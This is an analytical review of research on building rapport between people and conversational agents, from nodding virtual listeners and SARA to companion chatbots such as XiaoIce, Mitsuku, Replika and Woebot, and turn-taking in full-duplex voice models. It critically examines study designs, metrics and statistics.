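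The 2006 version added probabilities and context to the rules. For example, at a backchannel opportunity, a rule could make the character nod with a probability of 0.6 or look up with a probability of 0.2 if it was facing forward. Other rules could limit how often it moved. The system did not try to recognize words, so it would have applied the same rules to speech that sounded alike, whatever the speaker meant.

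Gratch's group first tested the Rapport Agent on 28 employees of their own institute, who watched a Sylvester and Tweety cartoon and retold it to a virtual character. The speakers believed that the character showed the movements of a person sitting behind a screen. The Rapport Agent controlled the character for 16 of them. For the other 12, the character turned its head and shifted posture at random, and never nodded. People talked to the responsive character for a median of 189 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the random one, and spoke more fluently. Some asked the responsive character whether it had followed the story so far, and continued only after it nodded.

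Although people talked for longer to the responsive character, only about 30% of them said afterwards that they had felt a connection with it, and several had tried not to look at it because its nods distracted them. The unresponsive character didn't nod at all, so the test couldn't show whether people talked for longer because of the nods themselves or because of their timing.

### The 2007 experiment: the same nods at the wrong moments

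To separate the two, Gratch, Wang and colleagues, in *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents*, studied contingent feedback, meaning a listener's responses timed to what the speaker is doing at that moment. They recruited 131 people from the Los Angeles area. Each speaker watched clips from a training video about sexual harassment and described them to one of four listeners:

- another participant, face to face (20 speakers);
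- the Rapport Agent (24 speakers);
- the same character replaying the movements that the Rapport Agent had made for an earlier speaker (24 speakers);
- a character that copied the head movements and posture of a real listener, but not the facial expressions (20 speakers).

The replay kept the number and style of the nods roughly constant but broke their connection with the speech. Again, everyone who saw a character believed that it represented a human listener. In the responsive and replayed conditions, that listener was actually the researchers' assistant. The experimenter asked for a favourite animal and gave the speaker's role to the person whose answer came first alphabetically, so the assistant always said "zebra" to become the listener.

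| Average | Face to face | Responsive | Replayed | Copied movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport scale (0–8) | 5.53 | 5.04 | 4.79 | 4.46 |
| "I felt I had a connection" (0–8) | 5.60 | 4.65 | 4.56 | 4.20 |
| "Understood each other" (0–8) | 5.55 | 5.35 | 4.88 | 4.80 |
| Trustworthy (0–7) | 4.89 | 3.65 | 4.56 | 4.40 |
| Likeable (0–7) | 4.63 | 4.15 | 4.67 | 4.55 |
| Distracting feedback (0–8) | 2.45 | 2.62 | 3.64 | 4.15 |
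| Words spoken | 319 | 345 | 403 | 353 |
| Filled pauses, such as "um" | 6.75 | 13.08 | 14.00 | 15.40 |

Gratch and colleagues concluded that the responsive agent was as good as a human listener at creating rapport, because the scores of 5.04 and 5.53 did not differ significantly. But with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. By the same standard, the replayed feedback also matched human listeners. Only the character that copied a real person's movements produced significantly less rapport than a face-to-face listener, probably because it left out the face. Human listeners often respond by smiling or frowning, which this character did not show, whereas the Rapport Agent always gave feedback that people could see.

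Speakers found the responsive agent significantly less trustworthy than a human listener. Its average trust rating was the lowest of the four, though not significantly different from those of the other two characters. An agent can therefore come close to a person on rapport and still be trusted much less, even when people think a person is controlling it.

To test timing directly, the researchers formed 12 pairs of speakers who had seen the same movements, well timed for one speaker and replayed for the other. Speakers who saw the replayed movements used more words (459 against 299), more filled pauses (15.8 against 8.0, or 6.1 a minute against 3.8) and more disfluencies overall (22.2 against 11.8). The researchers report no significant difference in how much rapport the speakers felt.

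They took this as the first experimental evidence that contingency matters for rapport, but the evidence is thin. They compared about 20 measures on 12 pairs and mention no correction for so many comparisons. Some of the extra "ums" came from talking more, though dividing the averages still gives 3.4 filled pauses per 100 words with the replay and 2.7 without it. Gratch's group had also treated longer stories as a sign of engagement in the cartoon study, but here people told longer stories to the badly timed listener. Good timing probably helps people speak more smoothly, but these results don't prove that it makes them feel more rapport.

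Whether an agent's feedback responds to the speaker may matter more to shy people. Kang, Gratch and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in *Does the Contingency of Agents' Nonverbal Feedback Affect Users' Social Anxiety?* and found that, with the replayed feedback, shyer speakers felt less rapport and more embarrassment and thought they had told the story worse. They found no such links with the responsive agent. But they analysed each condition separately, and a link that is significant in one small group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ. They also found that shyer speakers trusted face-to-face listeners less, which they saw as a reason to consider virtual listeners for social skills training.

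### More rapport, no more learning

Teachers who make eye contact, smile and gesture tend to get better results, so Gratch's group asked whether an attentive character could help people learn. In a 2009 experiment reported in *Can Virtual Human Build Rapport and Promote Learning?*, Wang and Gratch had people retell two videos to a character that gave the usual feedback, looked at the speaker without responding, or looked away. Participants also answered 29 questions about the videos. Wang and Gratch analysed 133 sessions.

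Rapport averaged 4.47 on an eight-point scale with the responsive character, 3.70 with the one that only looked and 3.66 with the one that looked away. This is better evidence than the 2007 study that feedback raises felt rapport, but it cannot show that timing was responsible because it compares feedback with no feedback. Test scores did not differ significantly (20.6, 19.9 and 21.2, respectively), and people who felt more rapport did not remember more.

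Wang and Gratch point out that the test was too easy, because at least 70% of people answered most of the questions correctly. The design also gave the character little chance to help, since people watched each video without it and met it only when they retold the story. The experiment shows that an agent can raise rapport without improving performance on the task, but it is a weak test of whether rapport helps people learn something difficult from a tutor.

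### Why teasing helps friends and harms strangers

All these speakers gave a monologue to someone they had just met. Cassell's group was interested in pairs who worked together repeatedly and wanted to explain its earlier finding that rudeness went with more learning among friends but less among strangers. The 2014 model by Zhao and colleagues is dyadic, meaning it describes the pair rather than one person's behavior. It separates people's goals, such as boosting a partner's self-esteem, from conversational strategies, such as praise, and from the words, glances and smiles used to carry out a strategy. Under this model, an insult can build rapport in one context and destroy it in another.

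In the model, the difference comes from what people expect of each other. Strangers have only the general norms of their culture to go by. When a teenager in the group's algebra recordings said they might like to be a chef, a stranger politely replied, "I'd think about that too." Rudeness at this stage breaks the only expectations the pair share and threatens the partner's wish for approval.

Friends have learned what the other will accept, and their private rules can replace the general ones. One teenager asked why a friend had to keep his hat on, heard that his neck was not supposed to be in the sun, and agreed that it was "really swollen and ugly". Teasing like this meets the friend's expectations and marks the two as a group with rules that outsiders do not know. In the model, however, an attack without any justification damages rapport at any stage, even between friends.

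In the recordings, Zhao and colleagues found that low rapport followed norm violations without a smile. When a violation came with a smile and the two then talked over each other, rapport was high among friends and low among strangers. Overlapping speech may show that friends are at ease and that strangers have not yet learned to take turns. In one low-rapport exchange between strangers, a tutor smiled and explained that the next problem was exactly the same, the other teenager said "I don't need your help", and the tutor talked over the reply. These are associations in 12 pairs of teenagers, and the researchers had not yet tested whether the behaviour caused the change in rapport.

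### Inside SARA

The group built these ideas into SARA, the Socially-Aware Robot Assistant. Despite the name, it was an animated character on a screen. It recommended sessions to attend and people to meet at conferences. *Socially-Aware Animated Intelligent Personal Assistant Agent* (Matsuyama, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2016) includes part of a conversation from a World Economic Forum meeting in Tianjin. SARA says it is "a little nervous" at its first conference and asks whether this is the user's first time too. When the user says it is, SARA says it finds it all overwhelming and bets that the user does too, then asks what the user hopes to achieve there.

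SARA's task reasoner selected what to do next, such as asking about goals or recommending a person. Three other modules handled the relationship by identifying what the user was doing socially, estimating the current level of rapport, and choosing a strategy for SARA's next remark.

#### Recognizing the user's strategy

In *Automatic Recognition of Conversational Strategies*, Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier on the hand-labelled algebra recordings to detect self-disclosure, references to shared experience, praise and violations of social norms. For each clause, it combined the speaker's words, voice, gaze, smiles and nods with the listener's behaviour at the time and in the previous turn. For example, "I" and "me" suggested self-disclosure, especially if the speaker looked at the partner and nodded. Smiles from the speaker and listener suggested a norm violation.

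The classifier's accuracy was 85% for self-disclosure, 84% for shared experience, 91% for praise and 80% for norm violations. But the researchers had balanced the data so that half of the clauses in each test contained the strategy, and guessing would have scored 50%. The strategies are rarer in real conversation, where a larger share of the classifier's alerts would be wrong. If one clause in 100 were praise and the classifier were right 91% of the time about both praise and everything else, then in 1,000 clauses it would find about 9 of the 10 cases of praise and raise about 89 false alarms, so only about one alert in 11 would be correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned to train on more natural proportions.

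Some of what it learned was also specific to the classroom and does not carry over easily to a conference. A glance at the partner's worksheet was a strong sign of praise, and "norm violation" included chatting instead of doing algebra.

#### Estimating rapport

The rapport estimator used rules about the order and timing of events. For example, a rule might be that if one person smiles, there is a 50% chance that the pair will be at rapport level 6 three to five seconds later. An algorithm searched the recordings for such rules, looking back up to 60 seconds from each of the observers' rapport ratings. It searched separately for friends and strangers and kept the top 6,000 rules for each.

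The estimator combined the rules in two steps. For each of the seven levels of rapport, one classifier weighted the rules that currently applied to classify whether the pair was at that level. A final equation then combined the seven results into a single score.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on pairs it had not learned from. The mean squared error was 1.26 for friends and 0.84 for strangers, compared with 2.12 and 1.65 for a simpler method that ignored timing, so the order of events clearly carries information about rapport. But the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was still about one point on a seven-point scale, which is larger than the differences between the conversations SARA later held at a conference.

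#### Choosing what to say

SARA's social reasoner chose among seven strategies: disclosing something, asking the user to disclose something, mentioning a shared experience, praising, acknowledging, following social norms and violating them. Depending on the strategy, SARA could greet a user with a polite request for their name or with "Hey buddy!" Romero, Zhao and Cassell list the conditions for each strategy in *Cognitive-Inspired Conversational-Strategy Reasoner for Socially-Aware Agents*. SARA could violate a norm only if rapport was high, the conversation had gone on long enough and the user had already broken a norm. Praise suited low rapport, unless the user had just praised SARA.

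The reasoner chose among strategies by passing energy through a network, much as REA's planner had chosen among remarks. Strategies likely to follow one another shared energy, and those that conflicted took it away from each other. Early on, this tended to produce polite talk, then self-disclosure, then praise to encourage the user to disclose something in return. SARA's violations of norms were mild. For example, after showing the Tianjin user a recommendation, it asked, "Well? What do you think?", which the system classed as partly a violation.

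Romero and colleagues report that social reasoning raised rapport by 35%, based on 228 conversations in which a hidden operator chose SARA's remarks. Rapport averaged 5.65 in turns that used one of the strategies and 3.17 in turns that used none, a difference of 35% of the seven-point scale. But the operator decided when to use a strategy, and may have done so mostly when a conversation was already going well. The researchers then tuned the reasoner on the recorded conversations and compared its choices with the operator's in those same conversations. These results don't show how users would have responded to the reasoner's own choices.

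### SARA meets the delegates

*Field Trial Analysis of Socially Aware Robot Assistant* (Pecune, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of SARA in the main corridor of a five-day conference whose participants included politicians, chief executives and religious leaders. The researchers analysed 69 conversations, which averaged about five minutes. The social modules ran automatically, but a person approved each task action and could reply with a stock sentence when a user asked something unexpected. Observers later rated the rapport in each 30-second clip from 1 to 7.

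SARA made 203 recommendations. Delegates accepted about 46% of them, rejected 8% as unsuitable or out of date, and turned down another 24% without giving a reason. The remaining 22% were relevant but too broad or already familiar. Delegates accepted reminders about sessions more often (49%) than introductions to people (23%), perhaps because an introduction involves somebody else and risks embarrassment.

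The researchers had expected good recommendations to raise rapport and bad ones to lower it, but found no evidence of either. Delegates also did not accept more recommendations when average rapport was higher. Rapport averaged 4.21, close to the middle of the scale, and changed little during a conversation, though it was slightly more likely to fall than to rise. With so little variation and so few bad recommendations, the researchers could have missed a connection. They also did not test a version of SARA without the social modules, so the trial cannot show whether those modules helped.

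Pecune and colleagues suggest that five minutes was too short for busy public figures to drop their politeness. Another possible reason is that SARA had learned about rapport largely from 13-year-olds doing algebra. Its design was also a limit, because the social reasoner only "decorates" what the task reasoner has already selected. If a delegate was losing patience, SARA could phrase its next recommendation differently, but it could not respond by ending the recommendations. In the same year, *Socially-Conditioned Task Reasoning* (Zhao, Madaio and colleagues, 2018) proposed a virtual tutor that factors in rapport when choosing its teaching actions, and reported evidence that this can help.

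In the trial, rapport was most clearly associated with the flow of the conversation. It was lower when SARA took longer to reply (a correlation of −.34) and when SARA talked much more than the delegate (−.50). Cause could run either way. Long speeches may put people off, or people who are already bored may say less and leave SARA to fill the time.

### Does rapport need understanding, or only good timing?

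Gratch's group pointed out that their agent had influenced speakers without understanding what they said. Zhao and colleagues replied that this approach imitates the visible signs of rapport but omits the goals and the relationship that give those signs meaning. They were not surprised that it made users more engaged, as other engaging displays do, but they did not regard engagement as rapport.

Part of the disagreement is about what "rapport" means. Gratch and colleagues themselves distinguish harmony within a single encounter from a sense of interdependence that deepens over time. Nods can plausibly produce harmony, but it is hard to see how they alone could produce interdependence, because an agent that registers no words cannot ask next week about something the user said today.

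Even within one conversation, a listener may need to understand what the speaker is saying. Gratch's group cite an experiment by Janet Bavelas and colleagues in which people telling emotional stories about themselves expected reactions to the key events, and struggled to tell the story well without them. A listener can nod at a pause to signal "go on" without following the story, but has to know that an accident happened to wince at it. The Rapport Agent's speakers described cartoons and training videos, and for those a nod may be enough.

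Those speakers also assumed that a person was listening and had heard every word when they gave the responsive agent 5.35 out of 8 for mutual understanding, almost the same as a face-to-face listener. The experiments therefore show that a system can give people a sense of mutual understanding without understanding them, as long as they believe that somebody does, but not whether it can do so when they know that nobody does.

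SARA's results did not confirm Cassell's view. Although SARA had a model of the relationship, its rapport with delegates stayed flat, and rapport was most strongly associated with delay and with who did the talking, as someone who stresses timing would expect. But SARA understood little of what delegates told it, and in five minutes it had no chance to use knowledge of a shared past. Neither group ran a fair test, which would vary timing and understanding separately, tell people they were talking to a machine, and bring them back for several weeks.

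The two requirements also conflict, because interpreting what someone has said takes time and a late reply can spoil the exchange. Pecune and colleagues proposed that an agent start planning its answer while the user is still speaking, and fill any remaining gap with a short remark such as "this session looks really interesting". Designers of real-time voice models later faced the same conflict with far more capable software.

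## 2014–2023: companion chatbots reach the public

While SARA spoke to conference delegates one at a time, chatbots with no body and little sense of timing were reaching huge numbers of people. The largest was XiaoIce, which Microsoft released in China in May 2014 as a companion with the character of an 18-year-old girl. People talked to it mainly by text, in messaging apps such as WeChat, and later also by voice. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, its developers Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) report 660 million "active users" in five countries by July 2018, but they define these as subscribers, so the figure does not show how many people talked to it regularly.

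XiaoIce's developers describe one user's conversations with the chatbot over about two months. In the first session, he tried out its functions. After two weeks he was discussing a Japanese comic, and after four he was asking what kind of boys girls like. By the 71st session, he was telling XiaoIce that a girl had turned him down that day. Social penetration theory predicts this progression, though the developers chose the example.

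### How XiaoIce chose a reply

Unlike the Rapport Agent, XiaoIce worked mainly from what the user said. It first filled in whatever a message left out. For example, when a user said he neither liked nor disliked "him", it replaced "him" with the name of the singer they had been discussing. Classifiers then labelled the message's topic, intent (one of 11 types, such as a greeting or a request) and emotion (one of five types), as well as the user's opinion of the topic. A stored profile supplied the user's age, gender, interests, occupation and personality. Heuristics used all this to specify the mood, opinion and character that the reply should have.

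Neither description included how close the user and XiaoIce had become, whereas REA had at least a crude measure of familiarity. XiaoIce's working memory also started empty in each session, so continuity depended largely on the profile.

The software then collected possible replies from three sources:

- **Stored conversations** supplied up to 400 replies to similar messages. The database held exchanges from the internet and, by May 2018, more than 30 billion from XiaoIce's own conversations.
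- **A neural network** trained on human conversations wrote up to 20 new replies, word by word. It combined the descriptions of the user (e_Q) and the intended reply (e_R) into one set of numbers, v = σ(W_Qᵀe_Q + W_Rᵀe_R), and used v in choosing every word. The network learned the weights W in training, and σ squeezes each result to between 0 and 1.
- **Lectures and news reports** supplied up to 400 sentences. A map of related topics widened the search, for example from Beijing to the Great Wall.

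A ranking program scored the candidate replies on relevance to the user's message, fit with the conversation, and match with the intended mood and character. For stored replies, it also compared the user's message with the one each reply had originally answered. XiaoIce then picked at random from the candidates above a set score. About 70% of its replies came from its own past conversations, so users in distress often received replies it had already given someone else.

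In a test, human judges scored replies from 0 to 2. The neural network alone averaged 0.40, stored conversations alone averaged 0.87, and the two together averaged 1.09. Even the combined system scored 0 on 23% of its replies.

### What a target of more turns rewards

Microsoft measured XiaoIce's success by conversation-turns per session, a metric its earlier paper *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) had set out. The average rose from 5 turns in 2014 to 23 in 2016 and then stayed there. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 9 turns for conversations between people in their user study, and treat the higher number as better.

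The same goal shaped the scores used to train the ranking program. A reply scored 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it was likely to keep it going, and 2 if it was empathetic, in character and likely to "drive the conversation". In one example, where a user had a stomach ache, asking whether the user had been drinking hot water scored 1, inviting the user to come and chat as a distraction scored 2, and no reply asked how bad the pain was.

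Zhou and colleagues anticipated the objection that a chatbot could pad its conversations. They averaged the number of turns over one to six months, reasoning that people would stop coming back to a chatbot that kept asking "what do you mean?" They also kept adding practical skills, such as reporting the weather, that shortened conversations but made XiaoIce more useful.

Averaging turns per session over a long period discourages gimmicks, but the average can also rise because people leave. Suppose half the users average 6 turns per session and the other half 14, with equal numbers of sessions. If the first half quit, the overall average rises from 10 to 14, although nobody is talking more. The number of users would reveal this only if it excluded subscribers who had stopped chatting. The average also doesn't measure whether users felt better afterwards, received good advice or neglected other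 people.

The number of turns did not change significantly when Microsoft tested XiaoIce's most distinctive feature, a module that modelled users' feelings. Zhou and colleagues still call the module effective, because XiaoIce's users on the social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. They give no figure for a comparison group, so other causes could explain the growth.

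XiaoIce's developers saw some of its dangers. They present its longest conversations, including one of more than 29 hours and 7,151 turns, as evidence of lasting relationships, but they also describe a 30-minute limit on sessions to make people take breaks. They ask whether users should stay in control if they are harming themselves by talking only to XiaoIce, and warn that its "perfect" personality could lead to addiction. They also report that Rinna, the Japanese version, sent users shop coupons and converted more of them into buyers than traditional channels did.

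Microsoft spun XiaoIce off as a separate company in 2020, and companions based on large language models have since taken over much of its role. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of virtual characters and AI companions, who named apps such as Xingye, Doubao and Character.AI. The researchers decline to treat engagement or attachment as a sufficient measure of a companion's value.

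### Mitsuku: seven conversations with an assigned stranger

XiaoIce's averages came from people who had chosen to talk to it. In a study published in 2021, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University instead assigned 118 people, mostly students, to talk to the chatbot Mitsuku. Steve Worswick had developed Mitsuku, now called Kuki, since 2005. It relied on prepared rules and had won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-like program, five times. Participants had seven conversations with it over three weeks, one every three days, each lasting at least five minutes.

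Enjoyment and the social processes the researchers measured declined over the three weeks, and feelings of friendship stayed low throughout, according to Ueno's summary in *Private Etymology* (2026). The researchers told van Zundert (2019), in *Interview on chatbots*, that participants were amused and impressed at first but disappointed after a few chats. Mitsuku repeated itself, barely recalled earlier conversations and sometimes replied incomprehensibly.

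Croes, Antheunis and colleagues (2022), in *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other*, coded the logs of all seven conversations that each of 60 randomly chosen participants had with Mitsuku. None of the participants had talked to Mitsuku before the study.

| Share of utterances | Participants | Mitsuku |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | 25% | 23% |
| Reciprocal self-disclosure | 16% | 9% |
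| Questions | 21% | 28% |
| Follow-up questions | 4% | 8% |
| Humour | 1% | 3% |

People also disclosed more intimate things than Mitsuku did. They disclosed more when it asked more questions, but this link was present from the start and did not strengthen. Participants' disclosure stayed level across the seven conversations, whereas social penetration theory predicts that it broadens and deepens. Mitsuku's disclosure fell from 28% of its utterances in the first conversation to 20% in the last.

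Croes and colleagues suggest that this lack of reciprocity may have held the relationship back. That is plausible, but their coding scheme counted answers to questions as reciprocity, so part of the gap may only reflect that Mitsuku asked more questions. The counts of humour and empathy are also hard to reconcile with participants' complaints that Mitsuku lacked both. Mitsuku joked more than the participants did and expressed empathy about as often, but counting sympathetic phrases does not show whether they suited the moment.

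The study had no comparison group talking to a person or a different chatbot, so some of the decline may have come from having to hold seven scheduled conversations, regardless of the partner.

### Replika: the people who stayed

*My chatbot companion* (Skjuve et al., 2021) found nearly the opposite in interviews with 18 users of Replika, a commercial companion chatbot. All of them considered their Replika a friend. Their relationships began superficially, out of curiosity, but as trust grew, they disclosed more and became emotionally involved. Later they sometimes talked to Replika less often but still valued it. They described it as accepting, understanding and non-judgmental and thought it improved their well-being. Its effect on the rest of their social lives was mixed, and some felt a stigma.

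These people were recalling friendships that had already succeeded, and memory can make such a history seem tidier than it was. Skjuve's group then interviewed 25 new Replika users over 12 weeks for *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022). Bonds again formed gradually and mostly as social penetration theory predicts, but users varied widely in when they began to disclose personal things and in what happened afterward.

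An update in 2023 changed Replika's personality for many users, and people were still using it in 2026. Nikolajczyk, Dogruel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Human Bonds*, interviewed 12 users and again found that self-disclosure deepened intimacy in stages. Users gained emotional support without expecting to give any. They acknowledged Replika's memory problems, but these did little to hinder their relationships with it.

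### How both results can be true

Suppose 1,000 people try a companion chatbot, and 950 lose interest while 50 grow attached. Researchers who assign the chatbot to a random group will find little friendship on average, while those who recruit established users will interview some of the 50 and hear that attachment grows with time. Both findings would be accurate, but neither group of researchers could predict how a particular newcomer will react.

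Some evidence suggests that people who keep using companion chatbots are unusual. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) describes a survey in which users felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, and only a family member ranked higher. They also felt about as close to human colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so the researchers suspected that the sample was unusually reclusive.

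Users also view companion chatbots more favourably than non-users do. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), 82% of users asked about relationships with these chatbots described only positive effects, compared with 25% of non-users. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether using a companion improved people's views or whether people with favourable views were more likely to try one and keep using it.

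Forgetfulness was a main complaint about Mitsuku but hardly seemed to matter to Replika's users. Self-selection also helps to explain this difference, because people who could not tolerate forgetfulness had probably stopped using Replika before anyone interviewed them.

Mitsuku and Replika also differed in their software. Mitsuku's rules gave many users the same prepared answers, while Replika combined stored replies with ones that a neural network generated, much as XiaoIce did. Sharma's master's thesis, *Human-AI Friendship*, compared four weeks with each chatbot and found that Replika drew more intimacy, which Sharma credits to its memory and personalization. This is weak evidence for any single cause, because the products differ in many ways. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026)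 gives some support to the Tilburg group's emphasis on reciprocity. In that study, a language model disclosed more than human partners did, and it also produced more closeness when people thought it was human.

Self-selection almost certainly explains part of the contradiction, and better software probably explains another part. These studies cannot show which part is larger, because none of them assigned people to use Replika and then followed them all, including those who disliked it. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024), a student thesis that notes the same contradiction, argues that group averages describe friendship poorly and turns to 11 individual case studies. These can show how a friendship develops but cannot establish how common such friendships are.

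### Woebot: a therapist's bond within five days?

The chatbot Woebot offered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, in daily conversations of five to ten minutes. It presented itself openly as a robot, with robot friends and habits. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes a two-week trial in which users still called it "a friend" and a "fun little dude". Woebot's maker closed the app in 2025.

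In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) measured this attachment with the 12-item version of the Working Alliance Inventory. Within five days of starting, 36,070 users gave Woebot an average bond score of 3.84 on a five-point scale. Published studies of CBT with human therapists had reported 4.0 for individual therapy and 3.8 for groups. Darcy and colleagues concluded that a conversational agent can quickly form a bond comparable to a therapist's.

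The sample was very large, but it included only about one in five of the 177,212 eligible people. The app invited them three to five days after they registered. Anyone who had already stopped using it was unlikely to see the invitation, and people who disliked Woebot had little reason to answer 12 questions about it. The therapy studies also lost participants, but not necessarily as many or for the same reasons.

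Timing complicates the comparison further. The scores for human therapy came after two to eight weeks, when clients had had some chance to be disappointed, while Woebot's came in the first week, when it was still new. Darcy and colleagues see the speed as the notable result, but a first-week score cannot show whether the bond lasts, and Mitsuku's users were also most enthusiastic at the beginning. The researchers compared the figures without a statistical test or a direct comparison group. They also worked for the company, which they list among the limitations.

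Woebot also asked the questions itself, in the chat. Users may therefore have answered politely, as Nass's participants did with computers in 1994, though Heyselaar could not reproduce that effect. It is unknown whether the effect applies to a friendly chatbot, but a neutral form outside the conversation would have removed the doubt.

A harder problem is that the scale may not mean the same thing for software. Three of its four bond items are about the partner's feelings: whether Woebot likes the user, appreciates them and cares about them even when they do things it does not approve of. A therapist might not like a client, so a client who agrees with such an item is judging how the therapist feels. Woebot's writers had scripted it to be warm to everyone, so a user could agree that "Woebot likes me" simply as a description of how it talks. Darcy and colleagues had changed only the word "therapist"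 to "Woebot", whereas Bickmore and Picard had reworded the item on mutual understanding to suit a computer. Answers to the 12 items were correlated, which shows that people answered consistently but not that the scale means the same thing for Woebot as for a therapist.

Users gave lower scores to items about the work of therapy. They rated the statement that they and Woebot respected each other at 4.20, but the statement that they were clearer about how they might change at 2.53. Five days is a short time to learn that, and human therapists might also score low so early. Still, the "human-level" result in the title is about the bond, which is the part of the alliance whose meaning is least certain for a machine.

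Even so, some people do feel a bond with chatbots. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (2025), a diary study, 18 of 26 people described a light or strong emotional bond with at least one chatbot in their own words. The Woebot data support only the modest claim that many people who were still using it after a few days, and were willing to answer questions, felt warmly towards it.

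Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) studied a rival app in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*. They obtained a bond score of 3.98 from 1,205 users with symptoms of anxiety or depression, again within five days. Three days later the average alliance score had risen, but only 226 people answered the second time. The alliance may have grown, or the users who felt least allied with Wysa may have stopped replying.

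## 2023–2026: how well language models read the person they are talking to

XiaoIce sorted each message into one of five emotions before choosing a reply. A large language model composes every reply word by word from the conversation so far, so it does not need such labels. If someone types "Mum's birthday today, the first without her", the model can respond to their grief even though they did not mention it.

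Earlier agents had an explicit model of their relationship with the user. REA stored numbers for familiarity and solidarity, and SARA estimated rapport on a scale from 1 to 7. A language model has no such variable unless its developers add one, so they cannot look up an estimate of closeness or set a minimum level for personal questions. According to Articulab's *Rapport management in conversational agents*, a project description from Cassell's research group, models without specific social training adapt little to the situation, agree with users too readily and favour short-term results over rapport that builds over time.

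Reading a cue, responding well to it and making the person feel understood are three different things. A friend may notice that you are upset and still say the wrong thing. A horoscope can make readers feel understood even though nobody has noticed anything about them. Most experiments measure only one of the three.

### Emotions and unspoken needs in text

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a complex situation they were dealing with, and each received a reply from an AI system or another person. The AI detected emotions better than the human responders did, and its replies made people feel more heard. However, the human responders were a modest standard of comparison because they were untrained, according to USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*.

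In a follow-up, outside raters found that the AI focused on emotional support and avoided giving too many practical suggestions. This suited the many people who describe a problem wanting acknowledgement more than advice, though they seldom say so. But a model that sympathizes with everybody would do just as well with these people, and would fail those who wanted practical help, such as how to appeal a parking fine. To show that a model identifies what a person wants, researchers would have to include both kinds of people and check that its replies differ.

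### From transcripts to sound

Many voice assistants chain three programs. One transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third reads the reply aloud. The language model receives only the transcript, so "I'm fine" in a flat tone after a long pause looks the same as a cheerful "I'm fine". Other models process sound directly, by converting it into small units much like the word pieces of a text model. Pitch, loudness and hesitation can then reach the model, although it may not use them well.

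Full-duplex models listen while they speak, whereas other models that process sound can still take strict turns. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moshi, an open full-duplex model, does this. Moshi processes the user's speech and its own as parallel streams of sound, alongside a running text of its own words. Every 80 milliseconds it produces another unit of that text, which may be empty. The model can therefore output silence, and it does not need a separate program to detect when the user has finished.

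In July 2026 OpenAI brought full-duplex conversation to ChatGPT with GPT-Live. It replaced a turn-based voice mode that had 150 million weekly users, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT's 'smartest voice model ever' is rolling out to everyone* (2026). Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* that GPT-Live acknowledges users while they are still talking. Torres (2026) reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-Live Voice That Talks Like a Person* that it can detect hesitations and respond differently to a frustrated question and a curious one.

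### Pauses, interruptions and "mm-hms"

A silence may mean that a speaker has finished or is looking for a word. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 systems tell the difference, using 30 hours of hand-labelled conversation between pairs of voice actors. A system scored a hit if it recognized the end of a turn within three seconds, and a false alarm if it reacted to a pause in the middle of one. The researchers tested the commercial systems in June 2026, a month before GPT-Live came out.

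| System | Turn ends recognized | False alarms at pauses | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s |
| OpenAI Realtime, silence and meaning | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 s |
| Voice activity projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 0.70 s |

A system that reacts to silence alone is fast, but it cuts in on half of all pauses. OpenAI's other mode waits longer when the words suggest the speaker has more to say, so it almost never cuts in on a pause but misses most turn ends. Voice activity projection, which predicts who will speak in the next few moments, struck the best balance. The figures for Gemini and Moshi are not quite comparable because Jiang and colleagues could judge these models only by when they began to talk, so their delays include the time they took to produce a reply. Moshi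 scored badly partly because it gradually fell silent in long sessions.

Human listeners did better than any of these systems. When turns changed without an interruption, they began speaking a median of 151 milliseconds before the other person finished, which is possible only if they predicted the end of the turn.

For an AI confidant, interrupting a pause is probably worse than answering late, because people often hesitate before saying something painful. *D2* (2026) presents a method for converting turn-based speech models to full duplex. The converted models took their turn at least 99% of the time when a user finished or interrupted, usually within about half a second. But they stayed quiet through only 19% to 25.5% of the artificial pauses in the test. Another model, BayLing-Duplex, stayed quiet through 72% of them but took more than five seconds to reply.

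Backchannels cause a similar problem while the agent is talking. A user's "yeah" may be the start of an interruption or only a sign of attention, and at the first sound nobody can tell which. In TurnBench, OpenAI's silence-based mode treated nearly half of all backchannels as interruptions. Voice activity projection waited about a second, caught 94.5% of real interruptions and made far fewer mistakes. A one-second delay may not seem rude, since the people in the recordings kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds after someone interrupted them. Every system tested on interruptions raised more false alarms in casual conversation than in argument, which is a problem for companion agents because their users mostly want casual conversation.

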